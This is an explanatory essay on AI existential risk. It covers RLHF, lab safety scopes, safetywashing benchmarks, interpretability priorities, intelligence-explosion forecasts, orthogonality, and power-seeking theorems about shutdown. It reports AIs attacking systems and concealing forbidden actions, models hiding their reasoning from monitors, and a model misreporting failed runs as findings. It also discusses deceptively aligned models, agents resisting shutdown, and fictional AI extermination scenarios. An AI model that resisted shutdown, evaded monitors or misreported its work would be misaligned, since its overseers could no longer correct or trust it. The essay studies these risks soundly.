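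Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, security and economics, but treated these as separate subjects. They also defined accidents by what the designer intended, which leaves out systems that harm people in the way their designers expected. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems with real cases and looks for aspects of each that the original scheme does not adequately address. For someone turned down for a loan, who bought the software and who hears complaints may matter more than whether the designer expected the outcome.

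### How learning from human feedback became a product

Two of the people who wrote *Concrete Problems* also worked on the method that later made chatbots commercially useful. A joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Dario Amodei was on the team, as were Shane Legg, who had already called AI the century's greatest risk, and Jan Leike, who later led OpenAI's Superalignment team. The abstract justifies the work by the practical need to communicate complex goals to a machine.

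In their method, a person watches two short clips of an AI agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour so that the preferred clips come out ahead. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of two clips, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Two options with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and an option with a two-point lead has about an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made, while the agent learns to earn high scores. Christiano and colleagues taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' actions. They also taught them some new behaviours with about an hour of a person's time.

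OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT, so a method for teaching goals that nobody could write down also helped turn a text predictor into an assistant that people would pay for.

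Companies now have good reason to pay for research of this kind whether or not they worry about extinction, so a funder who does worry can usually do more good elsewhere. (Whether such work also speeds up dangerous capabilities is a separate dispute.) But the method depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better, and this becomes harder as the answers improve. The method's success therefore did not solve the problem of scalable oversight, and made it more pressing.

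### What three companies put in scope

Shah and colleagues limit their plans at Google DeepMind to "severe harm", meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They set no exact threshold, but a fatal crash by a self-driving car falls below it, since fatal crashes happen all the time, and an existential catastrophe falls well above it. They chose this limit because developers can handle most risks by releasing a product in stages and fixing what goes wrong, but that approach doesn't work when even the first disaster would be unacceptable. On this reasoning, the biased hiring software discussed earlier is a real problem that others should address.

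They plan for severe harm from misuse, where a user gets the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, and from misalignment, where the system knowingly does such harm itself. They leave out honest mistakes by AI, which they expect ordinary safety engineering to make rare. They also leave out structural risks, where harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, because an AI developer can do little about those without new norms and institutions. The paper doesn't cover governance, though they call it "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

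More surprisingly, they set aside the novel risks of superintelligence for later. Their plan covers AI that at least matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They justify this by assuming that capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them, so researchers can test each generation before the next. However, they also consider it plausible that AI will speed up its own development and leave people very little time to react. If that happens, the work they postponed could become urgent within months.

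Anthropic divides work on AI's dangers among teams. Its *Alignment* describes a team that tries to ensure future models "remain helpful, honest, and harmless" and designs the personality of Claude, the company's assistant. *Frontier Red Team* describes a second team, which studies what AI means for cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. *Societal Impacts* describes a third, which measures how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another. The company's work on weapons misuse has concrete targets. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, which it had compared with outside hackers working for rewards.

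OpenAI uses the word "safety" more loosely. Its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) puts youth safety under the same heading as frontier model safety, and deals with jobs and deepfakes under "AI resilience". OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a tool for stopping AI workloads alongside new protections for teenagers. Its technical plans are closer to Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers containing models during research, testing and monitoring them when staff use them, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit superintelligence, gives its aim as keeping humanity in control.

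Present harms are therefore in scope at Anthropic and OpenAI, though often under another team or heading, while Google DeepMind's plan excludes present harms that are not severe. A lab can easily add a heading, and readers cannot tell from it how many people work on the problems it covers.

The permanent dictatorship run with obedient AI fits badly into Google DeepMind's scheme, because Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intentions. A developer who seized power this way would fall under neither category. Shah and colleagues say that their categories are not exhaustive, and a company may be the wrong body to plan a defence against itself. But someone choosing problems purely by existential risk would have to include this one.

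### The charge of safetywashing

Even research on the chosen problems may not be making AI safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety tests mostly measure general ability, so a company can raise its "safety" scores by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety. This criticism came from people who took the danger seriously. Several of them, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction the year before.

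They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and a model's position along it served as its capability score. They scored each safety test so that higher meant safer, ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

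| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (used in oversight research) | 0.78 |
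| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. These included the tests for scalable oversight, a problem chosen with superintelligence in mind. Most of the tests for bias, a central concern of AI ethics, measured something distinct from capability.

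They blamed the habit of reasoning backwards from distant dangers, and called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine-learning research. In their view, chains of plausible argument had failed to predict which tests would measure something other than capability. People had given similar reasons for studying every kind of deliberately misleading input, but scores on older tests that altered the wording of a text tracked capability fairly closely, while scores on jailbreak tests did not. They advised researchers to work on problems that persist or get worse as models grow, and to leave alone those that larger models will solve anyway. That advice is sensible, but following it still requires a guess about future models.

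The case against scalable oversight is weaker than it looks from the table. Oversight researchers use GPQA to test whether a judge can get the truth from a more knowledgeable system, which a model's own score does not measure. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers could hold the model fixed while comparing methods, but that this practice tends to lapse once a test becomes popular. Correlations across models also cannot separate the effects of ability and safety training, since companies that spend more on computing may spend more on safety too. A deceptively aligned model would do better on safety tests as it became more capable, so a rising score could conceal the danger.

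Later studies of much stronger models found weaker links between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models acting as agents would choose dangerous actions, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a test of alignment. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment scores for 21 models. Adding 19 more models shrank it to −0.16, though the margin of error still included the original figure. Among models from the same company, the correlation varied in sign and averaged near zero, while models of similar ability from different companies differed in safety. How a company trains its models therefore seems to matter a good deal for safety.

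A test can have a low correlation with capability without measuring safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests and found that those for the same capability usually ranked models similarly, while those for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias often ranked them differently. This may be because safety has many dimensions, as the study acknowledges, but a regulator would still learn little from a single "safety score".

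### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into components and studying how they interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think at different levels of abstraction. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was making good progress in translating internal activity into text.

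The other reasons concern what current models do. Researchers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is also harder to monitor in this way than an earlier model. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey's team has been helping to investigate why.

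Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda says the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features, but learned little in the first half of the year because it mainly measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed that activity. When the team tried them on practical tasks, the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour but worse than much simpler methods at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. Nanda is scathing about how little the search for near-complete understanding contributed to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 result, which needed only a subtraction.

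The history of human feedback suggests that research justified by distant risks can work. ChatGPT came five years after the 2017 paper, far longer than 18 months. The difference is that Christiano and colleagues could see at once whether an agent had learned to play a game, while the interpretability researchers had no good measure of how close they were to understanding a whole network. A distant aim seems to be a reasonable guide only when researchers can check their progress along the way.

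The teams have not given up the aim either. People feared that a superintelligence would hide its reasoning or conceal what it had done, and researchers can now directly study models that do this. Expecting superintelligence within a few years would be reason enough to choose an 18-month horizon.

The change leaves a gap. If a superintelligence could fool every test of its behaviour, people would still need a dependable way to see what it was planning, and fewer researchers are now working on the most ambitious version of that problem. Shah and colleagues had hoped that understanding a model thoroughly might one day let developers certify it as safe without testing every possible input, though they thought this was far off. Anthropic already uses monitors based on the new text-translation tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

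## Will AI far exceed human ability, and how fast?

The case for existential risk from superintelligence starts from three premises about capability: superintelligence is possible, it may come soon, and AI may go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The speed of this transition may matter more than its date, because Google DeepMind's safety plan, for example, relies on testing each generation of models before building the next. That would work better if the transition took ten years and ended in the 2030s than if it took six months and ended in the 2060s.

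The usual argument that superintelligence is possible is that brains are physical objects. The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and engineers face neither limit. They can also copy a trained system thousands of times. This is a good reason to think that something much more capable than a person could exist, but it doesn't show whether anyone is close to building it.

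### The feedback loop

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, has a modern version that needs no new hardware. Suppose a company uses its chips to run AI systems that do AI research, and they find ways to make AI software more efficient. The same chips can then run more of these researchers, or better ones, who make further discoveries. But discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

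Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

Suppose the AI researchers need 12 months to double the total. If r = 2, efficiency doubles twice in that time, which gives the company four times the workforce. The next doubling of the total takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 6 months. If r = 0.5, efficiency grows by a factor of only about 1.4 in the first 12 months, so the workforce needs 17 months to do twice as much work.

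| Doublings of total research | r = 2: months elapsed | r = 2: efficiency | r = 0.5: months elapsed | r = 0.5: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4× | 12 | 1.4× |
| 2 | 18 | 16× | 29 | 2× |
| 3 | 21 | 64× | 53 | 2.8× |
| 4 | 22.5 | 256× | 87 | 4× |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential at a constant rate. At r = 2, efficiency would become infinite after 24 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached its limits. An explosion might therefore stop well short of superintelligence or far beyond it.

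Estimates of r are rough. In a 2025 analysis for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The calculation above also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, although they would have to share the same chips for experiments.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down instead.

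One obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The condition that r exceed 1 already allows for this. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times over that period, while research effort doubled just over four times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5, well above 1 even though ideas had become much harder to find. The figure for chips may be a poor guide to AI software, however.

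Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI speeds up one part of research, the other parts still limit overall progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, applies this to programming. If coding takes half of a team's time and the rest of the work cannot go faster, even instant coding can only double the team's output. Kwa's colleagues disagree about how well this describes AI companies. The usual reply is that AI will get better at the rest of the work too, for example by choosing experiments well enough to need fewer of them. Some steps, such as waiting for a long training run to finish, are harder to shorten.

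Another objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. Thorstad concludes that even explosive growth in the inputs might bring only modest growth in intelligence. However, a linear gain on a test need not be modest. Chess programs gained rating points fairly steadily for decades, and in that time went from losing to amateurs to beating every world champion.

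The best recent evidence on these objections comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR interview staff and see internal data on training, computing power and benchmark scores. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it from continuing.

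Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding is still worth taking seriously because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But it does not establish that r is above 1, because even if r is 0.5, progress speeds up for a while when AI takes over work that people used to do, and then slows again as discoveries get harder.

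### Is intelligence one thing?

All this assumes that it makes sense to speak of machines becoming more intelligent in general. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity, and in the autumn of 2026 he argued about it with Scott Alexander. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. He challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September. Pinker declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in writing instead.

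Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and then an all-knowing superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can get the knowledge it needs about the world only by observation and experiment. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker had asked who cares whether the best self-driving system would also make a good babysitter.

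Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that the argument rests only on the common-sense observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects later models to be more intelligent still and eventually to surpass people. Progress will level off at some point, he says, but nobody has a good reason to expect this to happen just below the human level. Alexander also reviews Pinker's record, including his doubt in 2022 that larger models would fix failures like GPT-3's. GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there, but GPT-4 could.

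Alexander then argues that general intelligence may be real after all. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across animal species. Among AI models too, those that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. Ren and colleagues' single capability score for chat models relies on the same pattern.

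But a correlation across models does not mean any one model is equally good at everything. Each generation may improve at both mathematics and research planning while remaining much better at mathematics. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed in Arnold's *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), also finds the concept of intelligence problematic and thinks AI's makers understand it too narrowly.

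The risk claim does not require a single scale of intelligence. A system could endanger people if it surpassed them at skills such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion, even if it were much worse than them at other tasks. Pinker's point about experiments is a stronger objection to the premise about speed. A machine can prove theorems by computation alone, but it cannot find out in an afternoon how a new drug affects patients over five years. An intelligence explosion confined to software would avoid many such delays, since AI researchers can run their experiments on chips.

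Pinker's long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November 2026, opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI exterminates humanity, and mocks the forecast's timing. *AI 2027* had named 2027 as the most likely year, then about six weeks away, though Pinker notes that its authors' median dates were somewhat later. The two also disagree about whether a superintelligence would want power and about what the probability estimates are worth.

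### Can current methods get there?

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) objects more narrowly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build superintelligence. He says they would first need many major technical innovations, and that scaling up large language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that the models will find those innovations themselves as a "rhetorical crutch" that futurists have used since Good. He does expect the companies to cause harm, but more "cyber mayhem" than extinction.

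Newport may be right that scaling alone is insufficient, but the companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed, and give them tools and long periods to work. According to Alexander, an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians had failed to answer it for generations, so current methods can already exceed the best humans at some very hard intellectual work. Newport's dismissal of self-improvement also looks weaker now, because METR found that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's research when he wrote. It is still unclear how far such abilities extend beyond mathematics and code.

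### What the measurements capture

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025.

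The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

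People who follow these measurements closely have also had trouble predicting them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast looked much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks between the two measurements.

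OpenAI has released a different kind of evidence. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers measure success. They give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They then take the negative natural logarithm of that probability and average the results over many tokens to get the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A lower loss is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 25 per cent has a loss of 1.39 on that token, and one that gives it 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69.

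OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses (prediction errors) of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI can do comes from getting better at predicting the next token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year in relative terms before the change, and by about 17 per cent a year after it.

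The sudden change in early 2026 fits METR's finding at Anthropic, but it has other possible explanations. Larger training runs would also lower the loss, whoever designed them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small. Loss also misses gains from later stages of training, which made the models far more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while loss hardly changed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own falling curve on 4 December and also notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

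### Weak results on ordinary work

Models look less impressive on work that can't be graded automatically. The research group Epoch AI gave them tasks its staff do, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round the leading models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

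One of the mistakes bears directly on whether AI can do AI research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that required judgement. They removed one task, making a basic chart, because a model could now usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

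Hong (2026) reported in November that none of the six models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. The previous Fable model had scored 65 per cent in October, so if the two rounds are comparable, about half of the gap to 100 per cent closed within weeks.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI is a normal technology, was not surprised. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of AI progress and found it mainly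 in programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's trend with models' time horizons inside OpenAI and Google (the length of tasks they complete 80 per cent of the time). The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, a 40-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 19 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay could be very long, so the growth rate on real work matters far more than the current gap.

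An AI could surpass humans at writing proofs and still botch experiments. AI research includes a lot of programming that a computer can check, but it also requires deciding which question to ask and whether a strange result means anything. An intelligence explosion would need AI to become good at those decisions, or so fast at everything else that its poor judgement no longer limits progress.

### Forecasts

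The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had used time horizons to forecast when AI would take over coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear which horizon, if any, would be long enough, and began using other measures as well. The group then changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the report that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They all now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected this soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

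The forecasters reached similar dates by several methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028. Several of the methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The forecasters' earlier model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November, and they do not yet know why it was wrong.

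Others expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil gave his forecasts in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) in April and May.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
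| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
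| Institute's experts | The same | Median of 2050 |

The forecasts depend on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and the institute asked its panel to assume that the milestone comes this century. The panel's milestone is also easier to reach than superintelligence, so the disagreement is wider than the dates suggest. But the panel answered before METR's report and OpenAI's loss data appeared, and some of its members might now give earlier dates.

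The case for preparing does not depend much on the most aggressive forecasts. Erdil, for example, expects full automation to take until about 2040, yet he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within roughly two years at one in five.

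## Would a superintelligence have goals that endanger people?

A superintelligence could exist and do nobody any harm. The case for existential risk therefore needs premises about an AI's goals as well as its abilities, and it usually has four:

1. Great intelligence does not guarantee good goals. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. Whatever its final goal, such an AI would probably seek resources and its own survival (instrumental convergence).
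3. Developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend.
4. People could not correct the mistake in time.

The argument is much weaker if any of these claims is false. For example, an AI with a strange goal would not be much of a threat if it had no use for power, and developers who could choose an AI's goals precisely could choose safe ones.

A goal in this sense need not involve feelings. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the case for extinction risk, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. It never goes easy on an opponent out of mercy, and when the opponent blocks its plan, it finds another way to win. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, complicated tasks will need this kind of persistence, because obstacles keep disrupting plans. Plenty of useful software has nothing like a goal, but AI companies are deliberately building agents that keep working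 until they finish a task.

### Intelligence and goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *Instrumental Divergence* (J. Dmitri Gallow, 2024) gives the example of an AI that is as intelligent as you like and wants only to make paper clips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it does not predict that an AI will want such things. An AI that a company trains for some task may well end up wanting to do it.

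Some well-known sceptics accept a very similar view. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from a 2018 book, Steven Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thinks people fear ambitious machines because the intelligence they know best is their own, which natural selection combined with urges to dominate rivals and amass resources. He argues that engineers could just as easily build something like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make the same argument in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), writing that intelligence no more creates a drive for domination than horns do. They point out that female Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals, live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

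It follows from Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence might not be kind, and from Pinker's that it might not be cruel. Whether it would endanger people depends on which goals training would produce and what the AI would do to achieve them.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise another objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), arguing that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that AI will surpass humans, they mean general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on goals and give up bad ones. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A machine with only instrumental intelligence couldn't reflect on its goals as people can, so it would not surpass them in general intelligence, and a machine that could might reconsider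 a goal such as turning everyone into paper clips.

This shows that the argument needs careful wording, but an AI would not have to reflect on its goals to beat people at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Reflection might not change its goals either. A person can understand why others think cruelty is wrong and be cruel anyway, and MIRI notes that an AI could give the right answers in an ethics test without having human values. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, however, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Yudkowsky once assumed much the same. Nobody has shown that understanding a value leads an agent to adopt it, but there is no mind much wiser than ours on which to test this.

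Pinker considers the paper-clip story self-refuting, because it requires an AI that is intelligent enough to rearrange matter but fails to understand what its makers meant. He has a point about older stories in which an AI takes requests too literally, since current language models usually understand such requests well. But an AI could understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else, as employees sometimes do.

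### The same means for different ends

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, because it couldn't win games while off, and it would try to acquire more computing power to play better. Bostrom lists five means that are useful for many different goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and resources. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who has put probabilities on the steps of a similar argument, also includes power.

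None of this requires an instinct for domination, so it answers the point about elephants. In an example from MIRI, an AI has the goal of moving a ball up a hill, and a person who gets in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. An attempt to give the AI a new goal is also an obstacle, because an AI with a new goal would stop pushing the ball. Pinker quotes a larger-scale version from the end of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills the remaining humans because they are too much of an impediment. He calls most such scenarios preposterous, starting with the paper-clip maker that uses human bodies as raw material.

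A goal can also be too modest to justify long preparation. Gallow points out that if an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk. The danger comes mainly from goals that are open-ended or extend far into the future, because long preparation can help an AI achieve them.

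Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the related possibility that AIs will want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. States seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since states also leave each other alone because conquest is hard, and a superintelligence might find it easy. But even a slight concern for people could make a large difference if an AI had resources to spare, so it matters a great deal whether training instils at least that much.

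### A theorem about switching off

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle mathematically whether the worry came only from people imagining that machines are like themselves. They studied agents that always act optimally to get a reward that depends on the state of their surroundings.

Suppose a robot can choose whether to end up permanently in the kitchen, the library or the workshop, or switched off. Each outcome has a reward drawn at random from the same range. All four are equally likely to have the highest reward, so being switched off is best only a quarter of the time, and a robot that acts optimally will avoid it the rest of the time. With a thousand possible outcomes, being switched off would be best one time in a thousand.

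The kitchen is also best only a quarter of the time, but a robot can pass through it on the way to the library, while it can't go anywhere once it is off. A robot that prefers any of the three rooms therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues make the same point with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player immediately, the game has only one outcome, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most ways of rewarding those outcomes therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's real score.

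The theorem does not depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only 6 of these give the highest reward to switching off. So if one assignment leads a robot to choose shutdown, most rearrangements of the same rewards lead it to avoid shutdown. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that optimal agents "tend" to avoid shutdown.

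They define the power of a position as, roughly, the reward an agent could expect from that position if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 0.5, because it can only receive the reward for being off, which averages 0.5. A robot that can choose among the three rooms has a power of 0.75, the average value of the highest of three draws, so staying on counts as seeking power.

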